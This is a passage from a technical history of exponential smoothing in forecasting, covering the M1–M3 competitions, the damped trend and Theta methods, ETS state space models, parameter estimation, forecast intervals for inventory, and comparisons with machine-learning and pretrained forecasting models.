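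Makridakis and Hibon presented the work to the Royal Statistical Society, where several statisticians objected. Maurice Priestley argued that if a series follows an ARIMA model, the correctly fitted model gives optimal forecasts by definition. Chris Chatfield suspected that Makridakis and Hibon were more comfortable with simple procedures than with the Box–Jenkins method. Makridakis replied that the evidence contradicted the theory.

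Priestley's argument is correct but conditional. It does not establish how often a forecaster with 60 noisy observations will identify the right model, or whether the series will keep following it. Chatfield's objection was easier to test, because specialists could run the methods instead.

### The first M competition

Makridakis organised such a test, now known as the M competition or M1. In response to the discussion, Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues raised the number of series from 111 to 1,001, had experts run the methods they knew, added new methods and accuracy measures, and forecast further ahead (*The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, 1982).

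The collection had 181 yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly series from firms, industries and national statistics. The organisers chose them to cover a wide range, so they were not a random sample. Participants fitted each method to the early part of a series and forecast the last 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months from a fixed origin. For SES, the organisers used seasonally adjusted data and chose the α that minimised the squared one-step errors in the fitting period.

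The Box–Jenkins specialist needed more than an hour per series, so the three most laborious methods covered only 111 series, every ninth one in the collection. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error on these 111 series. Everett Gardner and Ed McKenzie computed the damped-trend row three years later.

| Method | 1 period ahead | 6 ahead | 12 ahead | 18 ahead | All horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
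| Naive2 | 8.5 | 17.4 | 14.5 | 30.8 | 17.8 |
| SES, seasonally adjusted | 7.8 | 17.2 | 13.6 | 30.1 | 16.8 |
| Holt's linear trend | 7.9 | 19.0 | 16.5 | 35.2 | 19.7 |
| Damped trend (1985) | 7.6 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 29.5 | 16.1 |
| ARIMA, Box–Jenkins method | 10.3 | 17.1 | 16.4 | 34.2 | 18.0 |
| Parzen's ARARMA | 10.6 | 14.7 | 13.7 | 26.5 | 15.4 |

Errors can be lower twelve periods ahead than six because only the 68 monthly series are forecast that far. SES had a smaller average error than the ARIMA models, with the largest relative gap one period ahead. The best entry was Emanuel Parzen's method, which removes the long-lasting part of a series with an autoregression, then models what is left. It did worse than SES one period ahead and better at six periods and beyond, except at twelve months, where the two were equal.

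A few series with very large percentage errors can heavily influence the average, so Makridakis and colleagues also ranked the methods on each series. Parzen's method had a slightly worse average rank than SES. Over all the data, none of the leading methods had an average rank significantly different from that of SES at any horizon.

The rankings depended on the type of data. On the 181 yearly series, many of which had strong trends, Holt's method ranked about one place ahead of SES out of 21 methods. On the 617 monthly series it ranked 0.15 places behind. Both differences were statistically significant, and they almost cancelled in the total. Simple methods did better on the sales of individual firms, while more elaborate methods did better on national economic series. Parzen's method, for example, had an average error of 11.2% on the national series in the subset and 18.4% on the firms'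 series.

The organisers suggested that elaborate methods offer no advantage when a series is very noisy, as one firm's monthly sales usually are. They also thought that some of these methods extrapolated too much trend. This was a hypothesis drawn from the results it was meant to explain, and the subset contained only 33 firm-level and 35 national series.

Several refinements that should have improved accuracy did not. Letting α adapt to recent errors did not improve on a fixed α. The US Census Bureau's elaborate seasonal adjustment did no better than a simple one based on moving averages. Preliminary work, like the 1979 study, found no sign that longer histories improved the relative accuracy of any method.

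The paper contained little interpretation, so the *Journal of Forecasting* invited comments. Armstrong and Lusk introduced them in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*. They noted that the competition was limited to methods that extrapolate a series from its own past, because the organisers had no data on causes such as prices or advertising.

### Damping the trend

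Holt's method did badly at long horizons because it extends the latest slope forever. SES avoids this by assuming no slope. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, proposed a compromise in which the trend fades as the horizon lengthens. Gardner was then working for an office that supported the Navy's supply system, where one model often had to forecast thousands of items.

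Write b_t for the slope and φ for a damping parameter, usually between 0 and 1. The one-step forecast is ℓ_(t−1) + φb_(t−1), and e_t is now the error of that forecast. The updates are

ℓ_t = ℓ_(t−1) + φb_(t−1) + αe_t

b_t = φb_(t−1) + αγe_t

where γ sets how quickly the slope adapts. The forecast h periods ahead is

ℓ_T + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) b_T

Setting φ = 1 gives Holt's method and φ = 0 gives SES. For values of φ between 0 and 1, the forecasts level off at ℓ_T + b_T φ/(1 − φ).

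For the spare-part orders, Brown's double smoothing forecast 131.7 for week twelve. With the same level and slope and φ = 0.8, the forecast is 127.4, and no later forecast exceeds 131.7. The forecasts are still too high if the jump was a one-off, but the error stops growing.

Gardner and McKenzie tested the method on all 1,001 series, choosing the three parameters to minimise squared one-step errors. The mean percentage errors were:

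| Method | 1 period ahead | 6 ahead | 12 ahead | 18 ahead | All horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped trend | 8.3 | 17.9 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 16.2 |
| Holt, Gardner and McKenzie's version | 8.7 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 24.8 | 18.1 |
| Holt, as run in M1 | 8.7 | 21.6 | 23.9 | 48.3 | 22.9 |

SES loses clearly to the damped trend method at the longest horizon. In M1, its error on the full collection was 16.9% at twelve months, almost equal to the damped trend's, but 26.1% at eighteen months, compared with 21.7% for the damped trend. In the yearly series, whose trends were mostly strong, the fitted damping parameter φ was below 1 only about 20% of the time, so the damped trend method usually behaved like Holt's. It damped the trend in more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series, where trends were more erratic.

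The two rows for Holt's method differ only in how the researchers set the starting values. The M1 team ran the recursion backwards through the data, which often produced negative starting forecasts that distorted the choice of parameters. Gardner and McKenzie instead started from a straight line fitted to the data, and the error at eighteen months fell by half. A benchmark's starting values must be specified as exactly as its formula. In slides for a 2016 symposium, Boylan asked whether the simple methods in M1 and M3 were described well enough for others to reproduce them.

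The damped trend has two more parameters than SES but reduced the error on the 111 series only from 16.8% to 16.1%. Its median error was about the same as that of Holt's method up to six periods ahead, so much of its advantage in the averages came from avoiding very large errors. This matters to someone who forecasts thousands of series without checking each one.

### M2 and M3

One remaining objection to M1 was that an automatic test on anonymous historical data cannot measure the value of what a forecaster in a firm knows about strikes, price rises and new competitors. The M2 competition, which Makridakis and several colleagues published in 1993, took place in real time. The organisers gave five forecasters 29 series, 23 from four companies and six on the wider economy, and let them ask the companies for more information. The forecasters predicted the following fifteen months, received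 the new data a year later, and forecast again.

The extra information barely improved accuracy. *Forecasting Accuracy and System Complexity* (1995), a survey of such studies, cites M2 among the evidence that simple methods did as well as or better than sophisticated ones. M2 had only 29 series, many from the same firms, so it is weak evidence about how the methods rank. It is still some evidence that expert judgement would not easily have reversed the result of M1.

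The M3 competition went back to a large collection. Makridakis and Hibon (2000), in *The M3-Competition*, compared 24 methods on 3,003 series, of which 645 were yearly, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 of other kinds. It was meant to repeat the earlier contests with more researchers and newer methods, in particular neural networks and expert systems, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition*. The organisers required at least 14 observations for a yearly series and 48 for a monthly one, and kept M1's horizons. They used the symmetric percentage error, sMAPE, as a main measure:

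| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | All 3,003 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive2 | 17.9 | 10.0 | 16.9 | 15.5 |
| SES, seasonally adjusted | 17.8 | 9.7 | 15.3 | 14.3 |
| Damped trend | 17.2 | 9.3 | 14.6 | 13.6 |
| ARIMA, chosen automatically | 17.7 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 14.0 |
| Theta | 16.9 | 9.0 | 13.9 | 13.0 |

SES was less accurate than the damped trend on every type of data, and on yearly series it was hardly better than repeating the last value. It was more accurate than ARIMA on quarterly data but less accurate on monthly data. Each monthly series contributes 18 forecasts, so monthly forecasts make up about 69% of the total and the last column mostly reflects them. Unlike in M1, the gap between SES and the damped trend did not widen with the horizon. It was 0.7 points one period ahead and 0.5 points at eighteen months.

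Averaging the forecasts of SES, Holt's method and the damped trend gave an overall error of 13.5, slightly better than any of the three alone. Gardner reports that rule-based forecasting, an expert system with 64 rules, was slightly more accurate than the damped trend on yearly series and about as accurate on the rest. Robert Fildes concluded from M3 that the damped trend is hard to beat when a forecaster must use one method for every series. Choosing a separate method for each series might do better, but nobody knew how to choose reliably.

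The results gave SES a lasting role as a benchmark, because new methods could not easily beat its accuracy and anyone could compute it in a few lines. Researchers still use the leading methods from M3 in the same way. For example, *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (2026) uses Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA as its forecasting models because they are robust, easy to apply and need little computation.

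### How the Theta method works

M3 was won by a new method, Theta, devised by Vassilis Assimakopoulos and Kostas Nikolopoulos. It splits a seasonally adjusted series into two and forecasts each part separately. Fiorucci, Pellegrini and colleagues (2016) set out the steps in *Models for optimising the theta method*. The method first fits a straight line, A + Bt, to the series by ordinary least squares. Then, for any number θ, it defines the "theta line"

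Z_t(θ) = θy_t + (1 − θ)(A + Bt)

With θ = 0, the theta line is the fitted line. With θ = 2, it is the original series with every deviation from the fitted line doubled. The standard method extends the θ = 0 line as a straight line, forecasts the θ = 2 series by SES, and averages the two forecasts, since the two theta lines average to y_t. In M3, the method's originators used this two-line version only for the monthly series.

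The line fitted to the eight orders rises 3.58 a week and reaches 126.5 in week nine. Smoothing the doubled series with α = 0.4, starting from its first value, gives 116.9. The Theta forecast is the average of the two, 121.7.

The original description took several pages of algebra. Hyndman and Billah (2001), in *Unmasking the Theta method*, which the *International Journal of Forecasting* published in 2003, proved that the method is equivalent to SES with a constant drift. The proof uses the fact that smoothing a sum gives the sum of the smoothed parts. Smoothing 2y_t − (A + Bt) therefore gives twice the smoothed series minus the smoothed line. After a long history, the smoothed line lags behind the actual line by B times the average age of the data, (1 − α)/α. The SES forecast of the doubled series is then

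2ℓ_T − (A + BT) + B(1 − α)/α

The straight-line forecast for period T + h is A + BT + Bh. Adding the two and dividing by 2 removes A + BT and leaves

ℓ_T + ½B [h + (1 − α)/α]

The forecasts start from the SES level plus half the correction for its lag behind a trend, then rise by half the fitted slope each period.

The same forecasts come from a recursion with a drift of b = ½B:

L_t = αy_t + (1 − α)(L_(t−1) + b)

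with L_T + hb as the forecast. To check this, set L_t equal to ℓ_t plus a constant, c. The recursion holds if c = (1 − α)(c + b), which gives c = b(1 − α)/α, exactly the correction above. With a finite history the correction has one more term, which shrinks like (1 − α)^T, and statsmodels' *The Theta Model*, the documentation of a Python library, includes it. On the orders, the recursion starts from 100, reaches a level of 119.9 in week eight, and adds 1.79 a week, which gives 121.7 for week nine again and 127.1 for week twelve.

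The result makes Theta a small extension of SES, but it doesn't explain why the drift should be half the slope. Gardner wrote that nobody knew why this drift was better than any other, or when to prefer a fixed drift to a smoothed trend. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the field, Thomakos and Nikolopoulos later explained the method's success in M3 by analysing it for series that behave like random walks.

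Halving the estimated drift can reduce forecast error. If the true drift is d and the forecaster has an unbiased estimate of it with standard error s, the expected squared error in the slope is s² using the full estimate, d² using none of it, and (d² + s²)/4 using half. Half is therefore the best of the three when the true drift is between about 0.6 and 1.7 standard errors, a range in which drift is hard to distinguish from chance. If M3 contained many series of this kind, both halving and damping the slope would improve accuracy. For a series with a strong, steady trend, halving the slope makes forecasts worse.

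Fiorucci and colleagues estimated θ for each series and refitted the line every period. The drift is (1 − 1/θ) times the fitted slope, so θ = 1 gives SES, θ = 2 gives the standard method, and a very large θ gives almost the whole slope. On the M3 data this version was more accurate than the standard method. However, they designed it after the M3 test data had been published, so it did not face the same test as the entries reported in 2000.

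### Why a simple rule holds up

SES did well in these competitions even though few of the series can have followed exactly the ARIMA(0,1,1) model for which it is optimal. Gardner collects several explanations that researchers have offered.

Some are about series that follow a different model. David Cox studied one such case in 1961, the first-order autoregressive process, in which each value keeps a fraction ρ of the previous value's distance from a long-run mean and adds new noise. If the variance of the series is 1, the expected squared error of a one-step SES forecast works out as

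2(1 − ρ) / [(1 + β)(1 − βρ)]

while the correct model achieves 1 − ρ². For ρ above 1/3, the best discount factor is β = (1 − ρ)/(2ρ), and the ratio of the two errors is then 8ρ/(1 + ρ)³:

| ρ | Best α | Extra squared error of SES, one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 19% |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 5% |

The loss is at most 19% for any positive ρ, provided that α suits the series. This limit does not hold further ahead, because the SES forecast stays flat while the series drifts back to its mean. With ρ = 0.9 and α = 0.94, SES has 55% more squared error than the correct model twelve periods ahead, and is less accurate than a forecast of the long-run mean. The limit also fails if ρ is strongly negative, so that high values tend to follow low ones. The best α is then close to 0, which makes SES forecast the mean.

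John Bossons showed in 1966 that SES is generally insensitive to a wrong model, especially when the mistake is to believe that a series is stationary and returns to a fixed mean. The local level model is consistent with this, since smoothing a series whose level is fixed loses far less accuracy than averaging one whose level moves.

Robert Rossana and John Seater gave an explanation in 1995 that applies to economic data. Statistical agencies often publish quarterly or yearly averages of things that change every day. Averaging destroys information about the original process, so the published series often looks like an ARIMA(0,1,1) whatever that process was. Gardner warns that some researchers have mistaken this artefact of averaging for evidence that the economy follows that model.

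Time averaging does not always favour SES, however. If a price follows a random walk and an agency publishes yearly averages of monthly values, successive changes in the averages have a correlation of about 0.25. In the ARIMA(0,1,1) model that corresponds to an α of about 1.26, outside the usual limits. With α held at 1, SES becomes the naive forecast and has only about 7% more squared error than the best forecast. But time averaging cannot be the main reason for SES's results in M1. It should help SES most on yearly and national series, but SES ranked lowest on those because it ignored their trends.

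Muth's proof assumes that the series began infinitely long ago. In the same year, Stephen Satchell and Allan Timmermann derived the exact weights for a finite history and found that exponential weights are surprisingly close to the best, unless the level's steps are exceptionally small compared with the noise. The difference disappears as the Kalman gain approaches its long-run value. With a signal-to-noise ratio, q, of 0.1, the gain is practically at that value after eight observations. With q = 0.01, the long-run value is 0.095, and the gain is 0.146 after eight observations and 0.099 after twenty. With q = 0.0001, the gain is still more than twice its long-run value after fifty observations, and a plain average would forecast better. Many series in the M competitions were short, so this result removes a reason to expect SES to fail on them, although it still assumes that the local level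 model is true.

SES may also compare well because its competitors can select the wrong model. In 2001 Rob Hyndman simulated series from an ARIMA(0,1,1) process and used a standard criterion, Akaike's, to choose among three ARIMA models, each with and without a constant. Although the correct model was always among the candidates, the chosen models had significantly larger squared errors than SES because the criterion often led to the wrong one. The problem was worse when the noise was not normally distributed.

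Including an unnecessary constant in a differenced model is especially harmful, because the constant is a drift, and an error in estimating it affects the forecast more as the horizon grows. For a random walk without drift, the expected squared error of a forecast 18 periods ahead is 18 times the one-step variance if the forecaster leaves the drift out. Estimating a drift from 40 past changes adds another 8.1 (18²/40) times that variance, an increase of 45%.

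Hyndman's simulation favoured SES because it used series generated by the process for which SES is optimal. It still counters Priestley's objection by showing that a forecaster can have the right model available and do worse because they have to find it. The advantage reverses on a series with a real and persistent trend, since SES can't represent the trend and its error grows with the square of the horizon.

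## From a rule to a statistical model, 1985 to 2008

SES did well in the competitions, but this did not satisfy the statisticians who called smoothing ad hoc and, like Zehna, wanted an account of how the data arise. Muth had given one for SES in 1960, but the criticism still applied to the method that Winters tested, which multiplies the level by seasonal factors. Ord, Koehler and Snyder (1995), in *Estimation and Prediction for a Class of Dynamic Nonlinear Statistical Models*, cite a 1986 finding by Abraham and Ledolter that no ARIMA model has both the forecasts and the updating equations of that method.

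OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*, a chapter of an online textbook, distinguishes an algorithm, which generates point forecasts, from a statistical model, which describes a random process and can therefore produce a distribution of future values. The distinction matters to, for example, a stock manager who expects 117 orders next week and also needs to know how likely 130 are.

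### A model with one error

Snyder (1988), in *Statistical Foundations of Exponential Smoothing*, justified smoothing methods with a model that has only one primary source of randomness. Ord and colleagues extended the idea to nonlinear methods such as Winters's, in work that the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published in 1997. For SES the model is

y_t = ℓ_(t−1) + ε_t

ℓ_t = ℓ_(t−1) + αε_t

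where the errors ε_t are independent and have mean zero and variance σ². Each observation equals the previous level plus an error, and the fraction α of that error stays in the level for good. With α = 0.4, a surprise of 10 extra orders this week raises the expected orders in every later week by 4. Since ε_t = y_t − ℓ_(t−1), the second equation is the error-correction form of SES.

Muth's local level model has separate errors for the noise and the step, so the forecaster never knows the level exactly. If a single error drives both, a forecaster who knows α and the starting level can calculate every error and later level from the data. The first observation gives the first error, which gives the next level, and so on. The smoothed level is then the true level of the process, so the smoothing recursion is sufficient and no separate Kalman filter is needed.

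The single error can look artificial, because a new regular customer and a one-off double order have different causes and need not occur in fixed proportion. According to Gardner, F. R. Johnston argued in 2000 that the equations were not really a model but an estimation procedure. Snyder and two co-authors replied that the one-error and two-error versions are both special cases of a more general model. For example, if the noise and the step are allowed to be correlated, zero correlation gives Muth's model and perfect correlation gives the single-error model.

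For α between 0 and 1, data cannot settle the dispute between the version with a single error and the version with several. Both imply the same ARIMA(0,1,1) process, so with normally distributed errors they give every possible series the same probability. Snyder, Koehler and Ord (1998), in *Lead Time Demand for Simple Exponential Smoothing*, point out that Muth had studied both. The case for the single error is practical, because it makes calculation easier and extends to methods for which nobody had found an exact equivalent with several errors.

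### Errors that grow with the level

In many business series, the errors grow as sales grow. A product that sells 1,000 a week usually has larger errors than one that sells 100. The multiplicative version of the model makes the error a proportion of the level:

y_t = ℓ_(t−1)(1 + ε_t)

ℓ_t = ℓ_(t−1)(1 + αε_t)

Now ε_t is the relative error, (y_t − ℓ_(t−1))/ℓ_(t−1). Substituting this into the second equation cancels the denominator and gives ℓ_t = ℓ_(t−1) + α(y_t − ℓ_(t−1)), which is SES again. The two versions differ in how uncertain their forecasts are. With additive errors, the standard deviation of the next observation is always σ. With multiplicative errors it is σℓ_(t−1), so a σ of 5% means 5 units at a level of 100 and 50 units at a level of 1,000.

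Ord and colleagues also allowed cases in between, in which the error's standard deviation is proportional to a power of the level, estimated from the data. A power of 0 gives additive errors and a power of 1 gives multiplicative ones. The recursion is the same for every power. Box–Jenkins practice was to transform the data, for example by taking logarithms, until the variance looked constant, and then fit a linear model. Ord and colleagues argued that smoothing is in this sense more general than the Box–Jenkins approach, and that this may partly explain its results in the competitions.

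They then wrote a model with relative errors for the multiplicative Holt-Winters method. Its recursion differs slightly from Winters's because the seasonal update divides the new observation by the level expected before it arrived, whereas Winters divided by the level updated with that observation.

Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2000) turned these examples into a system in *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods*. They combined four kinds of trend (none, additive, damped and multiplicative) with three kinds of seasonality (none, additive and multiplicative) to get 12 methods, and matched each method to one model with additive errors and one with multiplicative errors. Forecasters call these 24 models ETS, for error, trend and seasonality. SES is ETS(A,N,N) with additive errors and ETS(M,N,N) with multiplicative errors, where N means none.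 Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues brought the theory together in their 2008 book, *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing*.

The ETS and ARIMA families overlap, but each includes models that the other lacks. Every linear ETS model with additive errors has an ARIMA equivalent, but the models with multiplicative errors, trends or seasonality do not, so the old complaint that smoothing is only a special case of ARIMA no longer holds. Gardner concludes that smoothing is now the broader class, which is too strong if it means that ETS contains ARIMA. According to the documentation of tsmodels' *tsets package*, a software library, no smoothing model can represent an ARIMA(2,0,2) process with complex roots, which produces irregular cycles.

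A larger family of models did not necessarily produce better forecasts. Hyndman and colleagues fitted all the suitable models to each series in the M1 and M3 collections and chose one by Akaike's criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises every additional parameter. Gardner compared their results with those of the damped trend method applied to every series. The chosen models' average error was higher by 1.4 percentage points on the 1,001 series of M1, by 1.3 points on the yearly series of M3 and by 0.6 points on its quarterly series. On the monthly series of M3 the two were about equal. The theory did add a likelihood for each method and a way to calculate the uncertainty of its forecasts.

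### Estimating α and the starting level

Brown had advised choosing β from a narrow range, and stock systems often used the same constant for every item. Gardner writes that there is no longer any excuse for arbitrary parameters, because even a spreadsheet can search for the best ones. SES has two quantities to estimate, α and the starting level ℓ_0, usually by minimizing the sum of squared one-step errors.

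Only α needs a search. Suppose that the recursion, run from a trial starting level, gives the errors e_t. Raising the starting level by c raises the forecast for period t by cβ^(t−1), so each error becomes e_t − cβ^(t−1). The sum of squares is a quadratic in c, and it is smallest at

c = Σ β^(t−1) e_t / Σ β^(2(t−1))

For the eight spare-part orders with α = 0.4 and a trial start of 100, this gives a correction of 5.24/1.56, or 3.4, so the best starting level is 103.4. It lowers the sum of squared errors from 588 to 571 and changes the forecast for week nine by only 0.06. To find the best α, a program can repeat the calculation for each value from 0.01 to 1.00 and keep the one with the lowest sum.

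The likelihood gives the same answer when the errors are additive and normal. For given α and ℓ_0, the likelihood is highest when σ² equals the mean squared error, and its logarithm is then −(n/2) ln(SSE/n) plus a constant, where SSE is the sum of squared errors and n the number of observations. A smaller SSE always means a higher likelihood. With multiplicative errors, the best values are those that minimise

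n ln Σ (e_t/ℓ_(t−1))² + 2 Σ ln ℓ_(t−1)

so the same error counts for less when the level is high. The two versions of SES generally end up with different values of α, and therefore with slightly different forecasts, even though their recursion is the same.

A model with normal errors can produce negative sales. Ord and colleagues ran into this problem when they simulated quarterly series from their Holt-Winters model, and they discarded any run that fell to zero or below. To get 1,000 usable series, they discarded one run when each series had 32 quarters and 1,434 runs when each had 200.

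Makridakis and Hibon's 1991 paper, *Exponential smoothing*, tested how much the starting level and the criterion for choosing α matter in practice. They fitted SES to the 1,001 series of M1 in 25 ways, combining five starting levels with five criteria. The starting levels were the mean of the data, the first observation, zero, a value from running the recursion backwards, and a value fitted to the first third of the series. The criteria were the mean absolute error, the mean and the median absolute percentage error, the squared error and the cubed error. The average percentage error on the held-back data was between 16.7% and 17.1% in all 25 cases. Penalising low forecasts more heavily than high ones mostly changed only the second decimal place.

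It seems odd that a starting level of zero should do no harm. Gardner's explanation, which Makridakis and Hibon quote, is that the fitted α compensates for the starting value. The orders show the effect:

| Starting level | Best α | Week-nine forecast, best α | Week-nine forecast, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 119.0 | 64.0 |
| 100 (first observation) | 0.91 | 119.2 | 107.0 |
| 110.4 (mean) | 0.87 | 119.3 | 111.5 |

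A poor starting value produces large early errors, so the search selects an α that quickly reduces that value's influence. If the forecaster fixes α at 0.1 instead, the forecasts for the same week differ by almost 50 orders.

The result therefore applies to SES with a fitted α. It doesn't contradict Zehna, whose examples had a small fixed α and a short history, nor does it carry over to methods with more parameters. For Holt's linear trend, the same experiment gave average errors from 18.7% to 30.5%, with the highest coming from choosing the parameters by the median percentage error. Makridakis and Hibon added that their averages come from automatic forecasts of many series, so a forecaster with one important series might still gain by choosing carefully. They also repeated the test on 261 monthly series from the telephone company AT&T, all with a strong downward trend, and again the choices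 made almost no difference to SES.

How often the forecaster refits the parameters may matter more. Gardner reports that when Robert Fildes and colleagues tested this on the AT&T series, refitting before every new forecast was more accurate than fitting the parameters once or choosing them arbitrarily.

### How uncertain the forecasts are

With the single-error model, the forecast variance takes only a few lines to derive. Applying the level equation repeatedly from the last observation, T, gives the value h periods ahead as

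y_(T+h) = ℓ_T + α(ε_(T+1) + … + ε_(T+h−1)) + ε_(T+h)

The forecast is ℓ_T, and the rest is error. The h − 1 errors before the target period each contribute α²σ² to the variance, and the last one contributes σ². The variance is therefore

σ²[1 + (h − 1)α²]

With α = 0.4, the standard deviation of the forecast error is σ one period ahead and 1.66σ twelve periods ahead. Muth's model gives the same result, with the one-step variance σ² equal to the noise variance divided by 1 − α.

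For the orders, with α = 0.4 and the fitted start, the squared errors sum to 571. Dividing by 6 (eight observations minus two fitted quantities) and taking the square root gives a σ of about 9.8. If the errors are normal, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the forecast, from 98 to 137 for week nine and from 86 to 149 for week twenty. These intervals are wide because the jump in week five accounts for most of the squared error, and the calculation cannot treat it as a single event that may never recur.

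A stock manager usually needs the total demand over the m periods before a delivery can arrive. Brown's books multiplied the one-period standard deviation by √m, which is correct if the errors in different periods are independent. They are not independent when the level moves. All m forecasts equal ℓ_T, so if the level rises in the first period, every later forecast is too low as well. An error with k periods left after it adds itself once to its own period and α times to each of the other k, which makes 1 + αk in all. The variance of the total is

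σ² × [1² + (1 + α)² + (1 + 2α)² + … + (1 + (m − 1)α)²]

or σ² times the sum of (1 + αk)² for k from 0 to m − 1. For α = 0.2 and m = 2, the sum is 1 + 1.44 = 2.44, and its square root is 1.56. Snyder and colleagues calculated the multiplier of σ for many combinations, among them:

| α | 2 periods | 6 periods | 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the √m rule) | 1.41 | 2.45 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 1.49 | 3.09 | 4.67 |
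| 0.2 | 1.56 | 3.77 | 6.28 |
| 0.4 | 1.72 | 5.18 | 9.57 |

For α = 0.2 and m = 6 periods, the √m rule gives a standard deviation 35% too small. Safety stock set by the rule for a 5% risk of running out actually leaves a risk of about 14% if demand is normally distributed. Snyder and colleagues offer √m × (1 + α(m − 1)/2) as a quick approximation, which is never more than about 13% too low. In this example it gives 3.67, close to the exact 3.77. Snyder, Koehler and colleagues (2002), in *Exponential smoothing for inventory control*, derived similar formulas for methods with trends and seasons, so that safety stocks can rise before a busy season.

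Ord and colleagues tested the usual stock-control practice on demand simulated from their Holt-Winters model. The practice assumed that forecast errors do not grow with the horizon. On series of 80 quarters, the practice's 90% intervals contained the actual value 73% of the time one quarter ahead and only 42% of the time eight quarters ahead. Intervals calculated from a linear approximation to the model contained it 89% and 82% of the time. The approximation probably cannot do better than this, because the data were simulated from the model it assumes.

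The comparison was less one-sided on real data for quarterly retail sales in Canada. Over eight held-back quarters, the average error was 4.3% for the seasonal naive forecast and 5.3% for Holt-Winters. Holt-Winters gave narrower 90% intervals, which extended 5% on each side of the forecast at first and 15% by the eighth quarter, compared with 16% to 23% for the seasonal naive forecast. All eight sales figures fell inside both sets of intervals. A single series is too little evidence to rank the methods.

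The choice between additive and multiplicative errors usually has little effect on stocks. Snyder, Koehler and Ord, in *Forecasting for inventory control with exponential smoothing*, showed that smoothing remains appropriate when the error variance rises and falls with the level. Gardner describes a later simulation with such data in which the additive and multiplicative versions of SES led to nearly the same share of demand met from stock, except after a large jump in the level. When the level has been fairly steady, an average of past errors gives about the right estimate of error size for either version.

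All these formulas treat α, the starting level and σ as known. In practice the forecaster estimates them from the series, which may behave differently afterwards. Gardner notes that errors on new data are usually much larger than errors in the fitting period, and expects intervals to be too narrow when they assume normal errors. One remedy is to collect the forecast errors at each horizon with a rolling origin and take the interval from those.

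### What a fair benchmark needs

SES is now used mainly as a benchmark, so a careless implementation makes a new method look better than it is. The M1 procedure, which fitted α to seasonally adjusted data, is still a reasonable minimum, provided the seasonal factors are estimated from the training data alone. Fixing α at, say, 0.1 gives a different and often much weaker method, as the forecasts for week nine show.

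Classical seasonal adjustment estimates one fixed pattern from the whole history, so it does badly when the pattern drifts. In a 2026 simulation study, Ebrahim and colleagues generated monthly series with drifting seasonal patterns and forecast them with Theta, which applies SES after classical adjustment. Theta's MASE was 1.94 with 48 months of history and 4.16 with 200, because a longer history contains more of the outdated pattern. The seasonal naive forecast, which uses only the latest year, had a MASE of about 1 throughout. R's version of Theta failed in the same way, so the problem is in the method rather than one library's code.

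One of the other failures was a software fault. Ebrahim and colleagues ran automatic ETS, which selects a model from the family for each series, in the Python library StatsForecast, and then refitted the seasonal series with the R package *forecast*. On the drifting series with 96 months of history, StatsForecast had a MASE of 2.41 and R had 1.04. StatsForecast's optimiser had set the seasonal smoothing parameter close to zero, which keeps the seasonal factors almost fixed, while R's had set it high. The pretrained model in the study, Google's TimesFM-3, scored 1.12 on these series, much better than ETS in StatsForecast but slightly worse than ETS in R.

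Running a second library exposed that fault but would not have exposed another. With only 24 months of data, both libraries almost never chose a seasonal model, although Ebrahim and colleagues had set the season to 12 months. On series generated by an ETS process, automatic ETS had a MASE of 3.03 in StatsForecast and 3.30 in R, compared with 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast. Because the two libraries had similar errors, only the comparison with the seasonal naive forecast would have shown that both were wrong.

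## Machine learning and pretrained models against smoothing, 2018 to 2026

A neural network entered in the M3 competition in 2000 finished about average. Interest revived after neural networks succeeded at image and speech recognition, and by 2017 hundreds of papers had proposed machine-learning methods for forecasting. In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) complained that these papers typically tested one or a few series, often forecast only one step ahead, and did not compare the new methods with a benchmark. Makridakis and his colleagues had tried to replicate a 2017 article that reported very accurate forecasts of share prices. When their emails to its researchers went unanswered, they ran their own comparison.

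### Ten learning methods on 1,045 series

Makridakis and colleagues took 1,045 monthly series from M3, each between 81 and 126 months long, and held back the last 18 months. They compared eight statistical methods with ten machine-learning methods. A typical learning method was the multilayer perceptron, a small neural network. It computes up to eleven weighted sums of the last one to five values of the series, passes each sum through an S-shaped function, and combines the results with another set of weights. They trained a separate network on each series, with only about a hundred observations. The largest version has 78 weights to estimate, compared with two numbers for SES.

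The table gives the error one month ahead, the average error over all 18 months, and the computing time as a multiple of the naive forecast's. Comb is the mean of the SES, Holt and damped trend forecasts.

| Method | sMAPE, 1 month ahead | sMAPE, 18 months | MASE, 18 months | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive2 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| SES | 7.3 | 11.3 | 0.97 | 1.6 |
| Comb | 7.2 | 11.0 | 0.91 | 2.7 |
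| Theta | 7.2 | 10.9 | 0.90 | 1.7 |
| ETS | 7.1 | 11.3 | 0.92 | 57 |
| ARIMA | 7.2 | 11.3 | 0.89 | 74 |
| Bayesian neural network | 8.2 | 12.1 | 0.93 | 142 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 8.4 | 12.3 | 0.96 | 246 |

The two networks in the table were the best of the ten learning methods. The other eight, including the long short-term memory network (LSTM), had a higher sMAPE than Naive2 one month ahead. The LSTM, which carries a memory from each period to the next, had an sMAPE of 11.7%, although it fitted the training data more closely than SES did.

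SES had a lower sMAPE than both networks, but its MASE over 18 months was slightly higher than theirs. The MASE gap was widest beyond a year, where SES scored 1.29 and the Bayesian network 1.20. A flat forecast is at a disadvantage that far ahead if the series has a trend. The claim that statistical methods beat machine learning therefore holds clearly for Comb and Theta, but for SES it depends on the error measure.

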